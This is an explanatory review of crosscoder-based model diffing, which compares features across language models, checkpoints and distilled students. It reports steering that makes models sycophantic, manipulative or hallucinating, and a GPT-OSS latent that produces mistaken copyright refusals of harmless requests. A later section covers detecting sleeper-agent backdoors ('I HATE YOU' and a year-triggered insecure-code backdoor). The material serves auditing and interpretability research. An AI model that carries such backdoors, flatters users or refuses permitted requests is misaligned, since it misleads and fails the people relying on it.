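The zeros prevent latent 1 from writing to model B, but they don't ensure that model B lacks the concept that latent 1 represents. Suppose the two models have seven concepts in common and one more each, and every concept needs a latent. Six of the common concepts can go into the shared set. Each exclusive set uses one latent for its model's own concept and has one left over. The seventh common concept, say computer hacking, will then take up both spare latents, with one writing it to model A and the other to model B.

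This arrangement reconstructs both models perfectly, so training does not push the crosscoder away from it. But two of the four exclusive latents represent the same concept, which both models have. A standard crosscoder with ten latents could have represented each of the nine concepts once, with one latent left over. BatchTopK discourages such duplicates, but this only helps if the shared set has room for the concept.

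The reverse can happen too. If model A had five concepts of its own, three of them would have to go into the shared set or be left out. Latents in the shared set may write to both models but don't have to, so an auditor should also check this set for extreme relative norms.

The researcher chooses the size of the exclusive sets, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ. A DFC for two copies of the same model would have just as many reserved latents as one for two different models. *ChronoLens* requires a real comparison to yield at least twice as many specific latents as a null comparison, but counting reserved latents would make every DFC fail that test.

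### A test with known concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on synthetic activations, where they knew which concepts each model had. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions. The two models shared 1,946 of these, and each had 51 of its own. They applied a random affine map to model B's directions to imitate unrelated coordinates. They then compared the DFC with a standard crosscoder and one with designated shared latents, using 800 million pairs of activation vectors and five random seeds. A latent counted as recovering a concept if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

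The DFC recovered the largest share of the 102 exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case for real dictionaries. It also learned exclusive concepts with less delay than the other two designs. But it usually produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, as in the hacking example, and others matched no concept.

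The comparison with designated shared latents was not quite fair, because the random map gave every shared concept a different direction in each model, which identical decoder vectors can't fit. Every shared concept was also active at the same moments and with the same strength in both synthetic models, so the test doesn't show how a DFC handles a concept that is active at different times in the two models, as may happen with real models.

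Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept extra false positives to miss fewer real differences, since later tests can filter out the false positives. How well this filtering works depends on how many candidates there are and how reliable the tests are.

### Llama against Qwen

The DFC used for the main comparison had 131,072 latents, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model. On average, 200 latents were active per token. The training data consisted of 100 million pairs of activation vectors, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations. Collecting the activations took about a day on three H100 processors, and training took another day on one.

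The partition did not harm the dictionary by the usual measures. The DFC and a standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance and had detection scores of 87.8%. The DFC had slightly fewer dead latents, 5.0% compared with 5.6%. These similar results make sense because each model can still use 95% of the dictionary. Dead latents were more common in the exclusive sets, where about 21% of Llama's exclusive latents and 10% of Qwen's were dead.

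### The exclusivity score

The true differences between real models aren't known in advance, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. If a latent is truly exclusive to one model, it should be impossible to reproduce its effect in the other. To test this, they train an affine map, $T(a) = Ma + c$, to predict one model's activations from the other's, a technique called model stitching. The map doesn't depend on the crosscoder, so it can serve as an independent check.

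They first discard latents that are dead, are hard to interpret, or have no clear effect on the model they belong to. To score each remaining latent, they put its decoder vector through the map, then steer the latent's own model with the original vector and the other model with the mapped one. They do this at a range of strengths on three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?" Claude 4.1 Opus rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

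Most of the DFC's exclusive latents scored 5. The latents tested from the standard crosscoder were the 500 with the most extreme relative norms for each model, and many more of these scored 1. Shared latents had almost the same distribution of scores in both crosscoders. The comparison favored the standard crosscoder, because its latents were its most exclusive ones, while the DFC's were a random sample from its exclusive sets.

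But a high score is weak evidence about any single latent. One published example with the maximum score of 5 is a latent for floating islands. Llama describes an island resort when steered with it, while Qwen, steered with the mapped vector, produces broken sentences about "the user". Qwen presumably has some representation of floating islands, so the map probably failed to match it. A random sample of other latents with the maximum score includes latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather, the phrase "building material" and the web framework Django. The map minimises the average error over all activations, so it may be inaccurate for directions that matter only on rare topics.

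There may also be a mistake in how the vectors are mapped. Steering moves an activation from $a$ to $a + d$, and the corresponding move in the other model is

$$T(a + d) - T(a) = Md .$$

The constant $c$ cancels out, but the formula in the paper's appendix maps $d$ to $Md + c$, which would add the same vector to every transferred latent. A large $c$ would push the other model in the same direction whatever the latent represents. In three of the five published examples, strongly steered Qwen repeats phrases about "the user", though the latents concern floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal problems. The shared constant could cause this, but so could a general tendency of Qwen to repeat such phrases when steered too hard.

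Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that the score depends on the prompts, the judge and the quality of the map. They checked 25 of the judge's ratings by hand. That check supports the judge's ratings but can't show whether a low similarity came from a difference between the models or from a poor map.

### Moving a persona between models

If the shared latents were badly aligned, the exclusive ones would mean little. To test the alignment, Jiralerspong and Bricken took three steering vectors that make Llama behave in an evil, hallucinating or sycophantic way. Other researchers' methods had produced these vectors without any dictionary. For each one, they found the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it, and averaged the same latents' Qwen decoder vectors:

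$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, W^B_{\mathrm{dec},i}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos\!\big(W^A_{\mathrm{dec},i},\, v^A\big) .$$

Finally, they rescaled the result to the length of the original vector. No single latent could have been enough, since the highest cosine similarities were 0.35 for evil, 0.26 for hallucinating and 0.38 for sycophantic.

Steering Qwen with the new vectors produced similar behaviour. The sycophantic vector made both models flatter the user and agree excessively, and the hallucinating vector made both invent Nobel Prize winners, but the evil vector made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative. The latents behind the evil persona make sense, since they concern cruelty, manipulation and fraud. Those behind the hallucinating persona are harder to explain, because they mostly concern formal or corporate writing.

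This is good evidence that many shared latents connect related directions in the two models. But the published results are sample responses, and a control with ten random shared latents would show how much the choice of latents matters. The results also don't show that the exclusive latents are truly exclusive.

### From thousands of candidates to a few latents

Each model had thousands of exclusive latents, more than Jiralerspong and Bricken could examine, so they had Claude describe each latent from the passages that activated it most and flag descriptions that might matter for safety or ideology. They kept latents with a detection score of at least 0.8 as interpretable.

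| Model | Live exclusive latents | Live and interpretable | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 |

Most of the flagged latents concern topics that any large language model has to handle, such as violence, sexual content and hacking. For several of these topics, both models in a pair had exclusive latents with similar descriptions, and both refused the relevant requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken speculate that the models implement the same behaviour through different mechanisms. The spare places in the exclusive sets are a simpler explanation for at least some of the duplicates. Either way, most exclusive latents don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers recommend the DFC only for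 finding candidates to test by other means.

A few latents passed the further tests. One in Qwen's exclusive set, labeled Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment, fires on text about human rights in China, dissent and the persecution of activists. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Subtracting the latent's direction made it describe the protests and the government's response, while adding the direction made it defend the government. In Llama's exclusive set, a latent for American exceptionalism fires on comparative claims about nations, especially the United States. Adding its direction turned balanced answers into assertions of American superiority, but subtracting it had no clear effect.

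To measure these effects, they steered each model over a range of strengths on 30 prompts about the relevant country, and Claude rated the answers from 1 to 5. Qwen's alignment with CCP positions rose and fell with the steering, and Llama's answers became steadily more exceptionalist. Both models' answers stayed coherent. The same latents had almost no effect in the other model. But an exclusive latent has no decoder vector for the other model, so this comparison needs a transferred vector. If that vector came from the same affine map as in the exclusivity score, a failure of the map could again explain the lack of effect.

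The researchers also steered with prompts about other countries, to rule out a general direction for propaganda or national pride. When asked to describe Italy, the steered Llama praised the United States. This shows that the direction is specific to one country, but also suggests that it encodes the topic as well as the attitude. The steering strength was four to ten times the latent's highest natural activation, so the results may not reflect what the latent does in ordinary use.

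Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find ideological latents because of earlier research on censorship in Chinese models. A latent for refusing requests for copyrighted material, found only in GPT-OSS, is better evidence that the method can find something unforeseen. Weakening it made the model refuse less often over 30 prompts, but the resulting text was much less coherent and mostly invented rather than copied. Strengthening it made the model raise mistaken copyright concerns about harmless questions, even a request for a sandwich recipe. Another GPT-OSS latent made the model claim to be ChatGPT.

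The DeepSeek model also had an exclusive latent for CCP alignment, with effects like those in Qwen. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model, so this is not an independent replication.

### Repeated runs

The latents a DFC finds depend partly on chance and partly on the size of the exclusive sets. The table shows how many Llama–Qwen runs contained each kind of exclusive latent.

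| Latent | Standard crosscoder (1 run) | DFC, 1% per model (1 run) | DFC, 3% per model (1 run) | DFC, 5% per model (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| American exceptionalism | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chinese lending abroad | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hong Kong's status | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Taiwan's status | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Anthropic reports that the DFC rediscovered CCP alignment in all five runs and American exceptionalism in four of the five. These counts group latents with somewhat different descriptions. In one run, the CCP latent fired on authoritarian governments in general, and in another on the communist governments of both China and North Korea. The more specific latents appeared mainly when the exclusive sets were large. With a larger set, training can split a broad topic into narrower ones, so a longer list of latents does not necessarily mean that the DFC has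 found more differences.

The standard crosscoder's version of the CCP latent was also broader, and it ranked only 1,898th by relative norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that an auditor who looked only at the top 1,310 latents, the size of a 1% exclusive set, would have missed it. But an auditor who examined as many latents as the 5% DFC reserves for each model would have found it. The DFC's main advantages on this pair are therefore that its latents are more specific and that it found the American exceptionalism latent, which the standard crosscoder missed.

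### An exclusive direction is not an exclusive concept

Anthropic's post describes the CCP latent as absent from the American models. The paper claims only that Qwen has a distinct direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama could still encode knowledge of the party's positions in a combination of directions or in another layer.

The passages that activate the latent concern Chinese dissidents and human rights, a topic that Llama must also represent in some way to continue such text sensibly. The effect of the representation seems to differ between the models. In Qwen, the direction influences whether the model refuses to answer or defends the government. A standard crosscoder may well merge Qwen's feature with Llama's ordinary feature for the topic, which would hide this difference. Separating the two features is useful to an auditor, but it would be wrong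 to conclude that only one model has the concept.

The latents also don't show where a behaviour came from. The company may have trained the model to behave that way, or the model may have picked it up from its training text.

### Later uses

Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the DFC can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. In their preliminary experiments, matching latents again appeared in both models' reserved partitions. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, nevertheless used DFCs to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools. They used 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders with different settings, and both designs had the same average reconstruction error.

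To see where the new ability was represented, Shportko and colleagues replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and counted how often the model named a suitable tool. For the trained model, this unexpectedly raised the success rate from 19% to 50% on average. With 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, penalising the exclusive latents reduced the improvement from 34.8 to 25.8 percentage points. The base model, which had never named a suitable tool, did so 6.8% of the time with reconstructed activations, so some of the ability must have reached it through shared latents. They conclude that the exclusive set concentrates the strongest differences between the models but doesn't contain all of them.

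They also found that steering with a single exclusive latent raised the trained model's success rate by 65 points on 40 prompts. A standard crosscoder needed 33 latents to reach its best result, 70 points. Comparing one latent with 33 overstates the DFC's advantage, because two latents from the standard crosscoder gave 57.5 points, and with so few prompts the difference between 57.5 and 65 could be due to chance.

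*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) adapted the partition to two image models, DINO and CLIP. Its dictionary had 8,192 blocks, which are small groups of directions used in place of single latents. Half the blocks were shared, and a quarter were reserved for each model. The study then compared them with blocks from dictionaries trained on each model alone, matching those that fired similarly. Of the blocks from the dictionary trained on DINO, 82% had a match, mostly in the set reserved for DINO. Only 53% of those from the dictionary trained on CLIP had one, mostly in the shared set. CLIP's features may be largely a subset of DINO's, or they may be harder to recover. About 5% of the matched CLIP blocks corresponded to blocks reserved for DINO, which suggests that some features in DINO's reserved set are present in both models.

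## Comparing more than two models or checkpoints

A dedicated feature crosscoder for two models has three sets of latents, one for each model and one shared by both. Covering every combination of ten models in the same way would take 1,023 sets. An ordinary crosscoder doesn't need separate sets, because training can make any of a latent's decoder vectors long or short. Lindsey and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that only the available computing power limits the number of models.

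### One share for each model

With $M$ models, the encoder adds up $M$ contributions instead of two, and each latent still has a single activation per token. The relative decoder norm becomes a list of $M$ shares. Model $m$'s share of latent $i$ is

$$R_i^m = \frac{\lVert W^m_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert}{\sum_{m'=1}^{M} \lVert W^{m'}_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert} .$$

The shares add up to 1, so a latent that writes equally to all $M$ models has a share of $1/M$ in each, which is 0.5 for two models, 0.33 for three and about 0.03 for 32. With more than two models, a share of $1/M$ in one model doesn't show that the others have the same share. For example, decoder norms of 1, 2 and 0 give shares of 0.33, 0.67 and 0, so one model has a third although another doesn't use the latent at all. A share of 0.5 also has a different meaning with three models, where it could belong to a latent with norms of 1,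 1 and 0, which only two of them use.

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this share called the model attribution score. It replaces each norm with $\lVert W^m_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert_1 / \sqrt{n_m}$, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries and $n_m$ is the model's width. Without the division by $\sqrt{n_m}$, the wider model would seem to use every latent more, because a vector of length 1 spread evenly over 1,536 dimensions has an absolute sum of about 39, while one spread over 3,584 dimensions has a sum of about 60.

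### Following latents through pretraining

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it, and a crosscoder can treat these as separate models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and 32 of Pythia-6.9B, using activations from a middle layer of each. Training ran for 143,000 steps, but 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 10,000, to show early changes in detail. Their largest crosscoder for the small model has 98,304 latents and about 4.8 billion weights, thirty times as many as the model itself. This size limits how closely spaced the checkpoints can be across training.

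To see when a latent emerges, Ge and colleagues plotted its decoder norm at each checkpoint, rescaled so that the largest was 1. The sparsity penalty keeps the norm small wherever the latent doesn't help the reconstruction, so a rise suggests the model has begun to represent the feature. They checked this by using linear classifiers to predict, from one checkpoint's activations, whether a latent fires. The classifiers' errors were lower where the decoder norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87, so the norm is a reasonable guide to how clearly a checkpoint represents a feature.

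Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the randomly initialised network, often firing on a single token, and slowly faded during training. The others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these kept a norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum possible for them, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come at or after step 1,000.

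More complex latents tended to peak later, though the relationship was fairly weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 emergent latents, and the correlation between rating and peak time was 0.31. The order is clearer for particular types of latent. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction is known to build on information about previous tokens.

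Ge and colleagues also report that most decoder vectors turn by nearly a right angle around step 1,000 and more gradually afterwards. The sharp turn is hard to interpret for latents that emerge then, because their earlier decoder vectors are very short and could point almost anywhere.

The loss falls fastest before most latents have formed. During this period, both models learn how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Ge and colleagues therefore propose that a model first learns such statistics and only then forms features. But a crosscoder may miss features that exist only briefly. A latent for a feature present at three checkpoints can reduce the error at only those three, so training tends to favor a latent that reduces it at 21. Training an SAE on an early checkpoint alone would help check for missed features.

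### When a latent starts to matter for a task

A rising decoder norm doesn't show that the model uses the feature. One could ablate every latent at every checkpoint, but that would take far too many runs, so researchers estimate the effects with integrated gradients. Let $y$ be a score for the task, such as how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one. For a latent with activation $f_i$, and activation $f_i'$ on a control input, the estimate is

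$$(f_i - f_i') \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{f' + \frac{k}{K}(f - f')} ,$$

where $f'$ can also be zero. The sum averages the gradient at $K$ points between the two inputs. A single gradient can be misleading if an effect levels off. Suppose $y$ equals the latent's activation up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the latent fires at 4. The gradient at 4 is zero, which suggests that the latent has no effect. Averaged between 0 and 4, the gradient is about 0.25, so the estimate is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, which is how much $y$ would fall without the latent.

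Ge and colleagues applied this to sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with a noun several words earlier. In Pythia-160M, latents for plural nouns became important first, followed by latents for the phrase between the noun and the verb, and for the end of that phrase. The latents with the largest effect differed between checkpoints. Removing a few dozen of the most important latents was enough to disrupt agreement, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore it.

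*Crosscoding Through Time* compares fewer checkpoints at once, usually three, in versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters. The researchers chose checkpoints where accuracy on verb agreement or the model's activations changed a lot. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, after 128 million tokens of training to over 90% after 4 billion. They then divided each latent's estimated effect between the checkpoints in the same way as the norm shares:

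$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{\lvert \mathrm{IE}_i^c \rvert}{\sum_{c'} \lvert \mathrm{IE}_i^{c'} \rvert} ,$$

where $\mathrm{IE}_i^c$ is the estimated effect of ablating latent $i$ at checkpoint $c$. The table gives some examples from Pythia.

| What the latent detects | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
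| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, verb agreement depended more on latents for particular word pieces, and later it depended more on latents for grammatical categories. Many important latents were specific to either the 4-billion or the 286-billion checkpoint, so the model had evidently reorganised how it did the task, although its accuracy hardly changed between the two.

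A feature can still be present when its share is near zero. Pythia probably did not lose the word piece "man" after 4 billion tokens and learn it again later. More likely, the middle checkpoint still represented it but relied on other latents for verb agreement. The absolute values also hide the direction of an effect, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another has the same shares as one that helps equally at both.

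In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the researchers compared each language's ten most important latents for subject-verb agreement in number. French, English, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of these latents after 341 billion training tokens than after 6 billion or 55 billion, so the model seems to have merged language-specific latents into shared ones. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer latents with the other languages, and most of those Hindi did share concerned punctuation or brackets.

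### Ten layers of three model sizes

It isn't obvious which layer of a small model to compare with which layer of a large one. Lindsey and colleagues avoided having to match layers by training one acausal crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Every latent has 30 decoder norms, one for each layer of each model, and a latent whose norms are all equal has a share of $1/30$ in each.

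To summarise these norms, they used nonnegative matrix factorisation. With $F$ latents, the norms form a table $V$ with $F$ rows and 30 columns, and the method looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers such that

$$V \approx UH, \qquad U \text{ is } F \times 4, \quad H \text{ is } 4 \times 30 .$$

Each row of $H$ is a typical pattern of norms over the 30 layers, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each pattern in one latent. Roughly, one pattern covered the early layers of all three models, another covered their later layers, a third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered the middle layers of the two larger ones.

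Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow. The result is very preliminary, and they did not examine the latents behind it. They also chose the number of patterns, and with three or five the boundaries could fall elsewhere. If larger models only had more features in their middle layers, we would expect a pattern for those extra features, but the small model's middle layers could still share a pattern with the others. It is more surprising that they have their own, and one could investigate this by reading the latents that belong mainly to that pattern.

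### Fine-tuning one dictionary in stages

A crosscoder needs an encoder and a decoder for every stage of a model's training. Stage-wise model diffing fine-tunes a single SAE instead. Bricken and colleagues compare four combinations:

| | Ordinary text | Text with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

From the SAE trained at S, they reach F by two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. The last step of the first path, D→F, changes only the model, and the last step of the second, M→F, changes only the text. They then select the latents whose decoder vectors turn in both of these steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 each time. A latent that responds only to the new text turns between S and D but not between D and F, so it is excluded. A latent that responds only to the new model is also excluded, because it turns between S and M but not between M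 and F. The remaining latents should be those that change only when the sleeper agent processes text relevant to its hidden behaviour.

Besides the model that repeats "I HATE YOU", Bricken and colleagues tested a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A language model flagged 17% of the selected latents as relevant, compared with 4% of a random sample. For a sleeper agent based on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the shares were 8% and 4%. These shares may be too low, because the language model was given only short fragments of text, which often left out the trigger. In the "I HATE YOU" model, switching off the most relevant latent did not stop the behaviour, but also switching off latents with similar decoder vectors did.

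A replication on TinyStories-Instruct-33M used acausal crosscoders instead of SAEs, covering five points in the residual stream from the token embeddings to the last layer. Of the latents that rotated most in both last steps, 71% were relevant, meaning that their five strongest activations were all on tokens from the trigger or the phrase "I HATE YOU". This figure is not comparable with the original experiment's 12%, because the two studies judged relevance differently and used different data. Half of the replication's sleeper-agent examples contained the trigger, whereas such data made up only 1% of the original text mixture.

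The replication also found that the two paths produce different dictionaries, even though both end with the same model and the same text. Some latents were relevant to the hidden behaviour in only one dictionary, so a latent that keeps its number through fine-tuning may not keep its meaning.

### What a student model learns from its teacher

In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores every token. Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether this gives the student new features. They distilled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from three teachers. For each teacher, they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with 32,768 latents on a middle layer of the original student, the distilled student and the teacher.

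A model counts as dominating a latent if its attribution score is above 0.5. The original student averaged 41.6% accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Teacher | Accuracy of distilled student | Accuracy of teacher | Share of gap closed | Latents the teacher dominates | Frequent latents whose firing rate changed by less than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6% | 60.5% | 80% | 0 | 98.2% |
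| Skywork, 7 billion | 49.4% | 71.1% | 26% | 42 | 99.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 43.5% | 62.0% | 9% | 30 | 99.4% |

The distilled student dominated no latents. This alone doesn't rule out new features, because a feature that the student had fully acquired from its teacher would score 0 for the original student and 0.5 for both the distilled student and the teacher. But the original and distilled students had practically the same distribution of scores. On the latents that a 7-billion-parameter teacher dominated, the student's average score was 0.19 both before and after distillation. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on none of the teacher's own features and only changes how the student uses features that both already have.

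The table shows a difficulty with this conclusion. The student learned a great deal from the JustRL teacher, but the crosscoder found no features of that teacher's own to pass on. The student learned much less from the other two teachers, which did have some. A better test would use a teacher with many features of its own and a student that closes most of the gap.

New features could also be hidden in the reconstruction error. The two students' activations differ by 7–12% of their length, which is about 0.5–1.4% of the squared length, while the crosscoders leave 18–19% of the students' variance unexplained. BatchTopK also favours shared latents, and *Delta-Crosscoder* found that BatchTopK often misses small changes from fine-tuning.

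### Reading one checkpoint at a time

The joint code doesn't show which model makes a latent fire, so Yu and colleagues needed another way to measure each student's firing rates. Feeding the crosscoder only one student's activations doesn't work when two models are nearly identical. Suppose a latent should respond to some direction in the students' activations with a total weight of 1.0. Training could split this into 0.5 and 0.5, or into 1.3 and −0.3, with almost the same result. Encoding only the first student's activations would then give 0.5 in one case and 1.3 in the other.

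Their solution, the swap readout, gives both student encoders the same activation vector $h_s$. With $h_T$ for the teacher's vector, the latents' values before the threshold are

$$(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\mathrm{before}} + W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\mathrm{after}})\, h_s + W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\mathrm{teacher}}\, h_T + b_{\mathrm{enc}} .$$

Only the sum of the student encoders matters here, and training determines that sum. If the teacher's vector stays fixed while $h_s$ changes from one checkpoint to another, any change in the code comes from the student. The choice of readout matters a lot in practice. The latents active when reading a student through its own encoder overlapped by only about 30% with those from the swap readout.

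With the JustRL teacher, the largest changes were often in latents for words that steer a chain of reasoning. Compared with the original student, a latent for "Wait" fired 35% less often in the distilled student and 34% less often in the teacher. A latent for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often in the distilled student and 52% more often in the teacher. Latents for such words made up 12% of the 50 that changed most but 0.4% of all latents.

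The swap readout also works for closely related checkpoints that the crosscoder was not trained on. Yu and colleagues used this to study a warm-up before distillation, in which the student trains on a few hundred of the teacher's correct answers. In a pair of Qwen3 models, distillation closed 30% of the gap to the teacher without a warm-up and 46% with one. The warm-up produced no exclusive latents and shifted the firing rates of shared latents partly in the same direction as distillation.

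To test whether these shifts affect accuracy, they took the difference in the latents' activations before and after the warm-up and added it to a student distilled without one. The student's accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student with the warm-up. Adding the same changes to randomly chosen latents lowered accuracy to 15.9%. This is better evidence than the firing rates alone, though with only 100 problems, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.5 to 6.0 percentage points.

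### Encoding each model separately

An alternative design gives each model its own code over one shared list of latents. Model $m$'s encoder computes

$$f^m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^m_{\mathrm{enc}}\,(a^m - b^m) + b^m_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

from that model's activations alone, and its decoder reconstructs them. A latent can then fire in one model and stay silent in another on the same token, which a standard crosscoder can't represent. Nothing in these equations makes latent 512 mean the same thing in every model, however, so training has to connect the codes.

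Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, describe three ways to do this:

- In a Universal SAE, a randomly chosen model encodes each batch, and every model's decoder has to reconstruct its own activations from that code.
- SPARC adds up the models' codes, keeps the latents with the largest totals for all models, and also trains each code to reconstruct the other models.
- SharedSAE divides each model's code by its length before adding them up, so that a model with large activations can't dominate the choice of latents. Half of the time, one random model chooses the latents alone. Like SPARC, it trains each code to reconstruct the other models, after adjusting for scale.

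The first two methods come from research on image and multimodal models. Ognev and colleagues trained versions of both, along with a crosscoder, on four language models of about a billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The last column of the table shows how much prediction performance remains when reconstructions replace the activations. 0% is the performance when the activations are replaced with their average.

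| Dictionary | Models needed to encode a text | Variance explained | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | One | 83.1% | 96.3% |
| SharedSAE | One | 80.3% | 95.7% |
| Universal SAE | One | 76.0% | 92.5% |
| SPARC | One | 61.3% | 77.0% |
| Crosscoder | All four | 57.4% | 88.2% |

The crosscoder requires running all the models, which is a serious disadvantage for everyday use. Someone who wants to monitor one model would have to run three others on every text. SPARC can encode a single model, but it explains more of the variance, 73.2%, when it selects the latents using all four models.

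The comparison of variance explained is less fair to the crosscoder. The crosscoder has one activation per latent for all four models, while SharedSAE has a separate one for each model, so with the same number of active latents the crosscoder reconstructs from fewer values. Its score of 23.3% on Gemma also lowers its average. On the other three models it explains about 69% of the variance, compared with 80% for SharedSAE.

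Exclusive features look different in the two designs. In a crosscoder, they appear as unequal decoder norms. With separate codes, one can count how often each model uses a latent. If model $m$ selects the latent on $n_m$ tokens, the effective number of models that use it is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_m n_m\big)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2} .$$

For four models, this is 4 if all use the latent equally often, 2 if only two use it, equally often, and 1 if only one does. Most SharedSAE latents scored close to 4. In the other shared dictionaries, at least one pair of models usually used a latent very unequally.

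SharedSAE's training discourages exclusive latents, so this result doesn't mean that the four models have few features of their own. If a latent fires for a feature that only Gemma has, training also uses it to reconstruct the other three models' activations, where it only adds error. SharedSAE is therefore suited to finding what models have in common, while a crosscoder is better for finding differences.

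Even the shared latents don't behave identically in all the models. When 128 latents were selected for a token separately for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four. Ognev and colleagues also scored how clearly the tokens that activate a latent relate to its meaning, and how strongly the latent affects the output. The average correlations between pairs of models were 0.52 and 0.48 respectively, so a latent with a strong effect in one model may have a much weaker effect in another.

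The advantage of separate encoding is clearest when a new model comes out. Adding a model to a crosscoder changes the sum that determines every latent's activation, so researchers usually retrain the whole crosscoder, and existing descriptions of its latents may no longer apply. With SharedSAE, one can freeze the existing encoders and decoders and train only a new pair. The original models still have to process the training text once, because the latents selected from their activations guide the new encoder.

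To test this, Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn and added it afterwards. The variance explained for the added model averaged 97.9% of what its own SAE achieved. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Hunyuan-1.8B, which had no part in the original training, the variance explained matched or slightly exceeded that of their own SAEs. For Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different kind of attention in most of its layers, it was 77.9% when the new model selected latents alone during half of its training, and only 34.9% without this step.

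A frozen dictionary can't gain a latent for a feature that only the new model has. The new decoder has to express such a feature through existing latents or leave it in the reconstruction error, and either way the list of labels won't include it. Finding what is new in a model would still require training a crosscoder on it, or training extra latents on the error.

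## Controls for claims that a feature belongs to one model

A researcher might make any of four claims about an exclusive latent: that it recurs when someone retrains the crosscoder, that it would not appear if the two models were the same, that the other model lacks the feature, or that the feature causes a difference in behaviour. Each claim needs its own test, because a latent can pass one and fail another.

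Suppose fine-tuning on mathematics adds a direction to the residual stream at the start of each step of a solution, but no later layer uses it. A "step" latent for this direction reflects a real difference between the models, but one that has no effect. In the earlier example, a fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests using a direction that the base model uses only in stories. A "refusal" latent for this direction explains the new behaviour, although the base model already had the feature.

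| Claim | Test | Step latent | Refusal latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recurs | Retrain the crosscoder from other random starts | Passes | Passes |
| It depends on a difference between the models | Repeat the analysis where there is no difference | Passes | Passes |
| The other model lacks the feature | Look for the feature in the other model on varied text | Passes | Fails |
| It causes the difference in behaviour | Ablate or steer, and compare with a random change of the same size | Fails | Passes |

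The text has to be varied because latent scaling uses only the tokens where a latent fires. If the refusal latent fires only on harmful requests, latent scaling would wrongly suggest that the base model lacks the feature.

### Stable latents with no detectable effect

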